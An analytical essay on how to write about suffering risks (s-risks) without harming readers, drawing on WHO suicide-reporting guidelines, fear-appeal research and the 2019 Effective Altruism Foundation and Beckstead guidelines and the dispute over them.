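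Adding fear beyond a moderate level did not measurably increase persuasion. This finding does transfer fairly well to s-risks, because it concerns the strength of the message more than its subject. S-risks are extremely severe by definition, so a plain description of them is probably frightening enough. Including a scene of torment would cause more distress, and there is no good evidence that it would have any other effect.

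This suggests a limit, though it is only a proposal because nobody has tested it on s-risks. Writers would describe the terrible outcome once, in ordinary words, and give it no more space than they give to its low odds and efforts to prevent it. If readers can't act on the risk, writers would shorten the description of the threat and leave out any call to action. Writers asking AI developers to check whether their systems make threats can explain in some detail where such threats might lead, because developers could run the check soon. In an explanation for the public, they can leave out most of that detail.

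## What suicide-reporting guidelines can and cannot teach

Researchers who test climate messages have seldom checked whether frightened readers were harmed. Those who study news about suicide have checked for harm since the 1970s, because suicides appear in national death records. Their work has produced detailed rules for journalists. Many of these rules exist because some people imitate a suicide they have heard about, but most writing on s-risks describes nothing a reader could imitate. Whether a rule applies to writing on s-risks therefore depends on the reason for the rule.

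Anyone thinking about suicide can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, a local emergency number or crisis line can help.

### What WHO asks of journalists

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) published its first advice for journalists who cover suicide. The fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things to do and eight to avoid, and applies to social media as well as newspapers and broadcasters. The table gives the main advice and WHO's reasons.

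| Advice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Say where to find help, preferably at the start | The story itself may distress people, and a long list of services would overwhelm them |
| Lead with facts and avoid repeating myths | People tend to remember the myth and forget the correction |
| Tell stories of people who coped | Others in difficulty may adopt the same ways of coping |
| Take special care with celebrities | Glorifying the death may suggest that society honours it |
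| Take care when interviewing bereaved people and survivors | They may be in crisis themselves, and grief can distort memory |
| Look after the journalists | The work can affect them too |
| Keep the story off the front page and don't repeat it unduly | Further deaths are more likely after prominent or repeated coverage |
| Leave out the method, the place and pictures of the scene | Vulnerable people may copy the details, and a picture may come back to them in a later crisis |
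| Don't romanticise suicide or present it as normal or as a solution | Readers may come to see it as an ordinary response to difficulty |
| Don't give a single cause | Suicide always has several causes, and readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died |
| Keep headlines plain | Headlines exist to attract attention, and a sensational one defeats a careful article |
| Don't quote a suicide note | Quoting it can glorify the death and hurt the family |

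WHO asks journalists to balance the public's right to know against the risk of harm when they report on suicide, and encourages them to cover prevention and recovery. It also warns that flooding a community with coverage can do harm even when the aim is to educate.

Researchers call a rise in suicides after certain kinds of publicity the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who dies by suicide. They call the protective effect of stories about coping the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who overcomes a suicidal crisis when others remind him of alternatives.

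### Deaths after news reports

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips compared months in the United States with and without a front-page story about a suicide. According to WHO, suicides rose in 26 of the 33 months with such a story. More than 100 studies have followed. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) included 31 that met its standards and based its main results on the 20 with the fewest weaknesses.

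| What the media reported | Studies | Change in suicides | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| The method a celebrity used (deaths by that method only) | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

The studies of celebrities typically counted suicides in the four weeks after the news. In a country that normally has 1,000 suicides in that time, a rise of 13 per cent would mean 130 more. The rise was larger after the deaths of entertainers (17 per cent) than after those of other public figures (8 per cent), some of whom were regional politicians few people would have known.

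These figures come from comparisons of death rates before and after an event, so they can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths. Results varied a great deal between studies, and there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, which would make the 13 per cent too high. WHO calls the findings consistent, but an earlier review of 55 studies found a Werther effect in only 36 per cent of their results. Journalists in several countries have argued that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they work. That argument is hard to sustain for celebrity deaths, where the average rise held up in every check that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues made. It is stronger for ordinary coverage, although the five studies of general reporting usually covered only one day after the reports and did not separate careful articles from sensational ones.

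The review suggests three explanations for the rise. Readers may identify with the person who died, coverage may make suicide seem an acceptable response to difficulty, and details may influence how a vulnerable person acts. Research from South Korea supports the first. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily records from 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4 per cent more suicides within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. The increase was larger among people of the celebrity's own gender.

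All three explanations require a report of someone's death. An article on s-risks normally contains no such report, so the 13 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of the effect it might have.

### What happened in Vienna

The best-known success of reporting guidelines was on the Vienna subway, where suicides rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, describe how a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and persuaded the media to stop reporting such cases. Subway suicides fell by 75 per cent in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. WHO adds that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20 per cent.

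The researchers had no comparison city, and the media changed course just after a peak, when some decline was likely anyway. But chance is a poor explanation for such a large drop that lasted five years. It is less clear how far the lesson extends. Sonneck surveyed reports in Austria's two largest daily newspapers in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* and concluded that coverage, if it has any influence, has a substantial one only on particular methods. If so, the fall in the city's overall rate may have had other causes.

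Vienna's newspapers agreed to stop reporting individual suicides, whereas WHO now recommends reporting them carefully. The result is therefore better evidence for silence than for careful wording. Readers lost very little, because nobody needed the details. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, by contrast, also deleted the objections that frightened readers were looking for.

Suicide-reporting guidelines can help only if newsrooms follow them. WHO reports that Austria's national suicide rate fell after repeated distribution of the guidelines, with the clearest benefit in regions where the media cooperated most. Researchers in Australia, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong and Switzerland have also linked guidelines to better reporting, but only where newsrooms followed them. Compliance is far from complete. According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, coverage of a famous American actor's death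 in 2014 did not fully follow the guidelines, although they were well known by then. WHO reports 1,841 more suicides than expected in the United States over the following months, a rise of 10 per cent.

This experience suggests that publishing rules for s-risk communication may not be enough. The Austrian group dealt with a limited number of newspapers and went back to them repeatedly. Material about s-risks comes from forum users and video makers as well as a few organisations, and many of the people who produce it have no editor.

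### The dispute over a television series

News stories report real deaths, but some s-risk material is fiction or draws on fiction. The most disputed recent test of whether fiction can have a Werther effect is *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a schoolgirl's suicide and the classmates she blames, released at the end of March 2017.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues used monthly American suicide rates from 2013 onwards to forecast the rates expected without the series. Among people aged 10 to 17, the actual rates exceeded the forecast for most of the year. But the excess appeared only among boys, although the main character is a girl.

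Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, objected that suicide among young Americans had been rising since 2008 and that the forecast did not adequately account for this. After removing the long-term trend, Romer still found an increase among boys in April, the first full month after the series was released. But the increase in March was just as large, and nearly all of March came before the release. Among girls, there was a small rise in April only, which could easily have been chance.

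Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age and might well identify with a girl's distress. They also suggested that advance publicity could explain the increase in March. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that researchers would not expect a trailer to have as large an effect as the series. Romer has the better argument on timing. Harm to girls remains possible, and Romer thinks it likely, but monthly totals are too coarse to settle the question.

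*Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of 27 articles on the series, found reports of both harm and benefit. Some researchers found more suicidal thoughts and hospital admissions among young people, while others found less stigma and more willingness to seek help. The studies were too weak to support firm conclusions about cause.

Romer and colleagues surveyed viewers about the second season and found that some vulnerable people who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched at all. Those who stopped partway did worse, especially if they were already vulnerable. People who were struggling may have been more likely to stop, so the survey doesn't show that stopping harmed them. But a reader who stops halfway through an article on s-risks will miss any reassurance at the end, so it is safer to say near the beginning that the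 odds are low. WHO prefers sources of help at the start for the same reason.

### Stories of recovery

In 2010, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, by Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, analysed 497 media items and found that suicides had fallen in areas where stories about coping with a crisis reached many people. It named this the Papageno effect. *Is the narrative the message?* later also found that suicides declined after reports with a protective story, rose after reports with a harmful one, and did not change substantially after reports with neither.

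Experiments give stronger evidence about cause, but they measure suicidal thoughts, not deaths. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) used the original data from eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia. Some participants read an article or watched a video about someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis. Others saw comparable material on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination or the Boy Scouts.

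The main analysis covered 569 people whom the researchers considered vulnerable. Those who saw a recovery story had somewhat fewer suicidal thoughts than the comparison group, by 0.22 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.39), so the average person who saw one had fewer suicidal thoughts than about 59 per cent of the comparison group. Among all participants, the difference was close to zero (0.06 better, with an interval from 0.24 better to 0.11 worse). The stories did not clearly make people more inclined to seek help.

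The benefit is small, and nobody followed it for more than four weeks. Half of the trials measured it immediately after people had seen the story. In four of the eight trials, "vulnerable" only meant scoring in the upper half of the volunteers for suicidal thoughts. The researchers decided to focus on vulnerable people after they had registered their plan. This was sensible, since prevention is meant for these people, but it makes the main result less secure. The trials do show fairly well that the stories did no noticeable harm to the people one would worry about most.

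The real-world evidence comes largely from one song. In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who finds help, named after the telephone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which now answers on 988. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song “1-800-273-8255”*, used Twitter posts to identify 34 days when the song attracted most attention, then compared calls and suicides on those days with forecasts based on earlier years. The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9 per cent (4.6 to 9.2), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5 per cent (0.8 to 10.1).

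The rise in calls is convincing, because it was largest after the televised performance that drew the most sustained attention. The fall in suicides is less convincing, because none of the three events that made up the 34 days had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the overall fall was no longer significant when the researchers added two smaller events. Nobody knows whether the people who called, or those whose suicides may have been averted, had heard the song. The song also reached far fewer people than the Netflix series, and more than 15 times as many Twitter users discussed the series.

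### Asking is different from advertising

People sometimes avoid mentioning suicide to someone in distress because they fear planting the idea. Research reviews by Dazzi and colleagues (2014) and DeCou and Schumann (2018) found no sign that asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. WHO goes further, telling journalists that talking openly can give a person other options or time to reconsider.

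Research on asking people about suicide is consistent with research on news coverage of it. Mentioning suicide seems to be safe, and the danger comes from particular ways of presenting a death, such as glorifying it or explaining how it happened. But someone who asks a question can hear the answer and respond. Nobody does that for a person reading a headline, so the finding about questions can't show that every article on suicide is harmless.

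This evidence means that anyone replying to a reader frightened by s-risks can ask plainly whether that reader is having suicidal thoughts, without fear of making things worse. It also mildly supports the view that mentioning a terrible possibility does less damage than dwelling on it, though nobody has run equivalent studies on s-risks.

### Rules that carry over

WHO's rule against presenting suicide as a solution applies unchanged to writing on s-risks. Writers need to take particular care because they often compare terrible futures with human extinction, and a reader in crisis may apply a sentence about humanity to their own life. A writer who needs to make this comparison can say outright that it has no bearing on whether any reader's life is worth living. The comparison is often unnecessary, since the usual definition of s-risks doesn't refer to extinction.

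The rule against lurid detail also applies here, but for different reasons. Journalists leave out the suicide method mainly so that nobody copies it, and a description of suffering in the far future gives readers nothing to copy. However, WHO also warns that vulnerable people can recall a picture during a later crisis, and they could plausibly recall a vivid scene of torment in the same way. Research on fear appeals suggests that cutting such a scene is unlikely to make the piece less persuasive.

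Stories of coping are worth borrowing from suicide reporting, though expectations should be modest. Such a story might come from someone who was once badly frightened by the idea of s-risks and got better, perhaps by talking to friends or a therapist, or by no longer searching for one more forecast. In the suicide trials, accounts by people who had recovered seemed to help slightly more than a mixture that included experts and peers, although the difference could be chance. WHO recommends telling several people's stories and advises against making the person a hero, because a reader in distress may feel unable to match that example. One proposal based on this evidence is to put such accounts on pages that worried readers are likely to find. They would serve no purpose in a technical paper, since people in the trials who were not vulnerable gained nothing measurable from them.

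The advice to include sources of help also applies to communication about suffering risks. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and in all nine callers were less distressed afterwards. Some of that improvement would probably have come with time. WHO advises listing only a few good services, choosing ones that are open at all hours and checking their phone numbers regularly, and this advice applies unchanged.

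A crisis line does not suit every piece on s-risks, however. Any text that discusses suicide should include one, and so should a page for people frightened by the subject. In a paper about how AI systems bargain, a crisis line would suggest that reading the paper is dangerous. Yudkowsky's alarm about the basilisk gave a similar impression to people who had never studied it. Most worried readers need something milder, such as a clear statement of how unlikely the worst cases are. When and how to use content warnings is a separate decision.

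WHO's advice on myths is based on how people remember claims as much as on the risk of imitation, so it should apply to any subject. An article that opens with a false claim in bold and corrects it underneath may leave people remembering the claim. Someone explaining the basilisk could therefore give the simplest objection before describing the argument.

The guidelines also advise journalists who interview survivors to explain what wide publicity may mean for them, protect their privacy and, where possible, show them the text before publication. Someone who describes a month of terror about s-risks on an anonymous forum deserves the same treatment, and a writer who can't contact that person can leave out identifying details. Organisations that ask staff to read about vast suffering all day can follow WHO's advice to newsrooms and offer them a mentor and a chance to talk over what they read.

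### Rules that depend on imitation

The rules against naming a method or a place have no counterpart in most writing on s-risks, because a distant catastrophe has no location a reader could visit and no reader could carry it out alone. The nearest equivalent is technical detail that might help someone build a system that makes terrible threats. Such detail also deserves caution, but for a different reason, which is that a hostile expert could use it. Studies of suicide reporting don't show how much of this detail is too much.

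Guidance against prominent coverage is harder to apply to s-risks. A front-page story about a suicide reaches more people who might imitate the death, and researchers can trace the result in death records. S-risks involve no act to imitate, so the main reason for restraint is that a front-page story reaches many people who did not seek it out.

The same applies to coverage of celebrities. Reporters who linked the basilisk to Grimes and Elon Musk gave people an idea to look up, but no example of self-harm to follow. A celebrity's fear might make an s-risk seem more credible than the evidence justifies, and a reporter could counter this by quoting a researcher on how likely it is.

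WHO advises keeping the word "suicide" out of most headlines, but applying the same rule to "s-risk" or "suffering" would do harm. It would hide the subject from the people most likely to want to avoid it and make a calm explanation harder to find for people who need one. WHO's advice against sensational wording still applies, as does its suggestion that the author work with whoever writes the headline, since a careful article can run under a title someone else chose.

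WHO also recommends that news sites turn off public comments on stories about a particular suicide, or else monitor them. For s-risks, monitoring is the better choice, because commenters can point out flaws in a frightening argument, as they did with the basilisk.

### Where the two subjects meet

Hopelessness is probably the most important connection, and it doesn't depend on imitation. *Hope and Hopelessness* calls it a strong predictor of suicidal thoughts, and an article can make someone feel hopeless without mentioning anyone's death. Believing that the far future may go badly is different from expecting nothing good in one's own life, and many people believe the first without expecting the second. The anonymous LessWrong reader who feared personally becoming a victim no longer kept the two separate, and also mentioned suicide. Researchers haven't tested whether reading about s-risks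 makes people hopeless, so this is a reason for care, not evidence of a Werther effect.

The reporting guidelines apply in full to any article about the suicide of someone who feared s-risks, or AI in general, whatever else the article discusses. Imitation is a real possibility because other frightened readers may identify with the person. WHO's rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause is especially relevant. A headline that blames fear of AI would almost certainly be inaccurate, and would imply to people with the same fear that their situation leads to suicide. Campaigners would be wrong to cite the death as proof that the danger is real, as would critics who use it to argue that nobody should discuss s-risks.

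Violence committed in the name of preventing suffering could also inspire imitators. WHO says that there is less research on copying such attacks than on suicide, but some evidence that sensational coverage can inspire others. It refers journalists to recommendations to give the attacker less attention. The same advice would apply to an organisation or forum moderator who had to comment on an attack. They could condemn the violence and express concern for the victims without publicising the attacker's name, picture or manifesto.

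## Keeping readers from violent conclusions: the 2019 guidelines and their critics

In 2019 a few s-risk researchers wrote rules for authors because they worried that someone might read about terrible futures, conclude that humanity ought not to survive, and act on that conclusion. Careful news coverage of an attack may stop other people from copying it, whereas these rules were meant to prevent a first attack. They caused a dispute, partly because they circulated in private and a large grant arrived at about the same time.

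### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity then based in Berlin, ran a research institute on s-risks that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In its rules, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, single out three beliefs:

- On its present course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
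- People should always do whatever they calculate to be best by their own values, even against common-sense morality and the wishes of nearly everyone else.
- People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Vollmer and colleagues think that someone who holds all three is much more likely to hurt people, though not certain to. A pessimist who respects other people's rights may write pessimistic philosophy papers but won't attack anyone. Someone who ignores other people's rights but expects a wonderful future has no reason to prevent that future, though they may have other reasons for violence.

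Suppose that 10,000 people read about s-risks and a tenth of them come to expect a bad future. If 4 per cent of those pessimists would act alone against everyone else's wishes, and half of that group take their ideas literally, 20 readers fit all three descriptions. These numbers are invented, but halving any one of the three shares would halve the result, so the best belief to discourage is the one that is easiest to discourage.

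The Foundation didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it considered central to effective altruism, and it was already arguing against acting alone. The remaining factor was pessimism about the future, and Vollmer and colleagues decided that the field should advocate it less.

The guidelines also explain why violence would be wrong and self-defeating. It violates people's rights, and almost everyone opposes it. Even if one cares only about suffering, an attempt to end or cripple civilisation would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. It would also make peaceful work on s-risks nearly impossible, because nobody would trust the people doing it.

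### What the Foundation asked of writers

The Foundation meant its four recommendations to cover everything from scholarly papers to social media posts.

1. Writers should ask whether anyone could finish the text thinking that it might be good to cause human extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They should also consider what a garbled retelling might suggest. If a text praises such acts or suggests methods, and this is central to it, they should reconsider publishing. In general they should discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall".
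2. Writers who discuss the deeper questions anyway should go beyond academic custom and include some of the best arguments against their own position.
3. They should promote cooperation, for example by acknowledging that preventing extinction is also a good way to improve the long-term future.
4. They should put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

In the recommendation on balance, Vollmer and colleagues write that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. They think the best case for working on s-risks rests on moral views, or on how few people do so. A reader who concludes that the whole field considers humanity doomed has therefore misunderstood it. The Foundation also announced that it was preparing a narrower definition of s-risks to focus on the worst outcomes.

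Before writing, authors using the accompanying checklist ask whether a new piece would add enough to existing ones to justify its risks, and consider writing it with someone who disagrees. Before publication, they imagine their "least sophisticated reader" and check whether that person might come away more pessimistic than the author, or attracted to extinction. They also consider asking people with different values for comments.

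Whatever the topic, the Foundation refused to tolerate severe violence that almost everyone would call wrong, or advocacy of it. The ban clearly covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity. It doesn't cover stealing a laptop or lying to donors for charity, because neither is violent, although the Foundation considered many such acts wrong too. An activist who injures a guard in self-defence while rescuing hens is a borderline case.

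### What Beckstead asked of the other side

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, wrote a companion text, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for people who mainly want to prevent extinction. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.) He asks them not to imply that all will be well if humanity survives, since survivors might live with badly designed AI, wars between AI systems, or a single world power with bad principles. He also asks them to state assumptions that people with suffering-focused ethics might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average.

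Beckstead recommends ideas that work against extremism. One is moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Another is the unilateralist's curse. If 20 people separately consider a drastic act, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Someone who finds that everyone else has declined to act should suspect their own judgment. This is a strong argument against violence by anyone with an unusual theory of what would save the world, whether they fear suffering or extinction.

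Several leading figures and organisations endorsed Beckstead's text, including Bostrom, 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's research institute. The two documents fit together as follows.

| | Writers on s-risks | Writers on extinction and the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Good arguments against their own views, and moral uncertainty | The possibility of a very bad future, and their own contested assumptions |
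| Play down | The idea that the future could be bad overall | The idea that survival guarantees a good future |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |
| Advocating severe violence | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Knutsson's objections

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, had been a researcher at the Foundation's institute. Stefan Torges, one of the Foundation's directors, sent him both documents in July 2019. By the end of the month Knutsson had asked the institute to remove him from its website, and in October he criticised the arrangement in a long online essay about effective altruism (Knutsson, 2019).

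One objection was secrecy. The Foundation asked recipients to check with Torges before sharing its guidelines, and Beckstead's text was not meant for publication either. Readers could therefore see articles without knowing that the writers were following shared advice about which ideas to mention. Knutsson pointed out that both the Foundation and Open Philanthropy advertised their openness.

The funding also troubled Knutsson. Open Philanthropy awarded the Foundation $1,000,000 in July 2019, and Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager at the Foundation that the grant might not have been made without the guidelines. He also says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them. When Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had attached conditions, a spokesman replied that it had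 nothing to add to its web page about the grant. Torges did not answer similar questions.

Knutsson described three occasions when staff of the Foundation had approached people about academic work or discussed doing so:

- Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper, "The World Destruction Argument", that a journal had already accepted. The paper deals with the objection that certain moral theories would, if taken literally, approve of killing everyone. Critics raise this against theories that count only suffering, and Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. He refused, and Torges dropped the matter.
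- Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar on pessimism about the future. Knutsson did not know what Torges said, and wrote that a warning to be careful about extremists would have been fine.
- Jonas Vollmer, the Foundation's other director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting a question about the paper on a forum if the question had used the words "world destruction".

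Knutsson's broadest complaint was that the Foundation discouraged a legitimate philosophical position. Its guidelines advised authors to say less in favour of pessimism and suggested texts to cite against it, including Beckstead's own dissertation and work by his colleagues. He said the rules bound people the Foundation employed or funded, and that staff also encouraged university researchers to follow them. He thought this undermined research, which depends on people being free to test ideas against each other.

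Knutsson did not believe that fear of violence was the only motive. Several endorsers had promoted forms of utilitarianism that critics also accuse of justifying killing, and he suspected them of wanting to hold back views that competed with their own. This part of his case is weaker, because people can sincerely worry about one dangerous theory while overlooking the dangers of another. But the motives were certainly mixed, since Vollmer and colleagues openly list "increased access to large donors" among the expected benefits of cooperation.

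Most of the dates and messages in Knutsson's account come from correspondence, but his view of the grant rests partly on one conversation. When he wrote, he could no longer see the July version of the Foundation's guidelines and had only one from September. He believed that staff had softened the text after he complained. He wrote that he did not accuse anyone at the Foundation of malice.

### The replies, and whether the trade was fair

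Many of the forum commenters disliked Knutsson's essay. One thought it reasonable to ask people not to encourage the end of the world, and criticised him for publishing private messages and for not giving the people he accused a chance to respond. Another thought a shorter, better-researched essay on the same themes could have been valuable. Knutsson agreed it was fair to say he should have done the job properly or not at all. He had not asked for comment partly because he feared for his safety if word got out that he was preparing the essay.

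The commenters' complaints about his methods don't settle whether the arrangement was proper. The Foundation conceded a good deal on that question at the end of 2019, when it published both documents, agreed with members who had asked for transparency, and said it regretted not publishing them sooner or seeking feedback more systematically. It said the guidelines would help ensure that people who came to care about s-risks also rejected violence.

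It also said that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. That is good evidence that the guidelines and the money were connected, but it doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition. If the Foundation spent the grant evenly over its two years, it would have $500,000 a year, about half of its planned 2020 budget of $994,000. (Part of the money was for grants to others.) An organisation that depends so heavily on one funder has reason to please it even without a stated condition.

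Another commenter thought the exchange was unequal. People who want as much happiness as possible already regard a future full of suffering as a disaster, so they give up little by mentioning one, while people with suffering-focused ethics were expected to cite arguments against their own moral views and soften their criticism of other views. A Foundation staff member replied that both documents recommended discussing moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter conceded in the end that the exchange might still be fair.

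The wording supports the commenter on the main point, because only writers on s-risks were asked, as a general rule, to leave out an opinion that some of them held. But Beckstead made a real concession by asking the other side to state its moral assumptions. The Foundation also gained influence over what other people wrote. When Torges sent Knutsson the documents, he reported that the Foundation had already commented on important material for 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. He expected more such opportunities, although "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". A researcher who mainly wanted protection against s-risks might gladly accept that exchange, but someone who wanted to defend a pessimistic philosophy would lose by it.

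### What became of the guidelines

The Foundation promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and to drop them if necessary. By then it was operating as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which postponed the evaluation by a few months in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. According to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, staff then talked to Open Philanthropy and extended their commitment until at least the end of 2022. They had not been able to devote as many resources to the project as they wanted, so they planned a more thorough effort for 2022.

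The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* reports no evaluation and doesn't indicate whether the commitment continued. The Center appears never to have published a reassessment or replacement, so the guidelines' current status is unclear.

The Center remained cautious beyond the promised review. In 2022 it thought that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and it left much of its research unpublished. Staff admitted that this caution limited their outreach, and they expected the community to keep growing slowly unless they reached more people within effective altruism. In October 2023 the Center did release DiGiovanni's beginner's guide, which focuses on how to reduce s-risks, as the 2019 guidelines recommend for public writing.

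### Violence in 2025 and 2026

Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific cases of wrongful aggression when they wrote. Two later sets of criminal cases are relevant to their fear, but neither confirms it.

One case involves the Zizians, a group that reporters describe as cultlike. The group comes up in debates about AI because several members had moved in the same circles as LessWrong users. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, links the group to six deaths, which does not mean that its members killed six people. The Maryland prosecution concerns guns.

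In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged a member of the group with murdering her parents, who were shot at home on 31 December 2022. The authorities don't believe she acted alone (The Canadian Press, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). The district attorney acknowledged that there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) also connects her with the fatal shooting of a border patrol agent in January 2025.

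No court has yet decided these allegations. None of the charges depends on what the defendants believed about AI or future suffering, and prosecutors can win a murder case without proving a motive. So even convictions might not show whether ideas about AI played any part. The group's origins are a reason to investigate that possibility, but they don't establish it.

The other case is an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse a Texas man of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the house. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped the suspect, and who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence for a trial.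 Details of the defendant's mental health also emerged that day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The target suggests a connection with AI, but it doesn't show whether the attacker feared extinction, resented the company or had some other reason. Even if he did fear extinction, his case would not fit the Foundation's theory very well. A person who attacks an AI company to save humanity presumably thinks the future is worth saving, and so lacks the pessimism that Vollmer and colleagues wanted to reduce. Beckstead's arguments against acting alone would apply to him, as would the ban on violence in both documents.

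Mental illness can also lead to violence without any philosophical argument. In the unrelated Quebec court cases that Hudon and Pagé collected, some violent defendants had psychotic delusions about AI. Asking philosophers to write less about pessimism would probably do little to prevent such violence.

No attack by an s-risk pessimist has been confirmed, which is mildly reassuring. The danger may always have been small, the field's caution may have worked, or very few people may have read about s-risks. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how many people hold the three beliefs and what those people do.

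### Preventing harm without suppressing a view

Given this evidence, the Foundation is right to ban the advocacy of violence and to explain why violence is wrong. Doing so barely hinders legitimate research and would be worthwhile even if the danger were tiny. Its request that people say less about pessimism is harder to justify, because it has a real downside and nobody has shown that it prevents attacks.

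The harm is greater when many authors follow the same advice. A single writer who leaves out a gloomy opinion has only chosen a different subject, but if a whole field does so, readers will get a false idea of what its members think. The Foundation told writers to choose honesty over cooperation, but that safeguard works badly for omissions, because an article can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Readers who later discover the omissions may also distrust the reassuring things that the same authors sincerely believe. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the basilisk damaged his credibility in a similar way.

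Still, "censorship" is too strong a word for most of what happened. Knutsson's paper kept its title, and an organisation may decide what its employees publish in its name. The approaches to outside academics are harder to defend. Academics often make friendly suggestions about each other's abstracts, but a suggestion is harder to refuse when it comes from someone who can help decide who gets funding.

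Optimists about the future can also be dangerous. Knutsson took precautions because he feared that someone who placed great importance on a vast, happy future might see a critic as standing in its way. Beckstead likewise warned that discussing matters of cosmic importance alongside the idea that only results count could lead people to do harm. Rules against fanaticism should therefore apply equally to optimists and pessimists.

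Given this history, a philosopher who argues that the future will probably be bad could keep the argument and explain in the same text why it gives nobody a reason to hurt people, and why violence would probably increase suffering. The explanation should come early, like any other reassurance. An editor would have good reason to refuse a text that praises an attack or gives practical help with one, but not a text that merely reaches a gloomy conclusion.

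A second proposal is to publish any shared rules about what authors should say, along with the rule writers' names and any related funding. The Foundation came to regret its delay in publishing, and such disclosure would have answered several of Knutsson's questions. Researchers can still privately share texts containing information that would help an attacker.

The Foundation asked people to tell Vollmer about anyone who advocated violence or was seriously considering it, and Beckstead named two contacts elsewhere. These contacts can investigate someone and exclude them from a community, but they can't stop a crime. Anyone who learns that a person is planning an attack should call the police first.

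## Writing the piece: scenarios, probabilities, warnings and venue

A text can condemn violence clearly and still frighten people needlessly. Whether it does depends largely on where the author publishes it, which scenario they describe, how they state the odds, what they suggest readers do, and whether they add a warning. The venue comes first because it limits the other choices.

### Venue and audience

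The table proposes limits for five venues. The limits are stricter where the author has less control over who reads the piece and how much of it they see.

| Venue | Likely readers | Scenario | What the piece itself must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | Colleagues the author knows | Whatever the question requires | A publication date, or a reason not to publish |
| Technical paper | Specialists | The full mechanism, without portraits of victims | The assumptions behind any probability |
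| Forum post | Enthusiasts, and anyone with a search engine | One paragraph | A definition and the odds near the top |
| Newspaper or magazine | Adults who came for other news | Two or three sentences | The odds beside the scenario, and a headline to match |
| Mass-audience video | Anyone, including children | One or two sentences with abstract pictures | The odds, spoken aloud |

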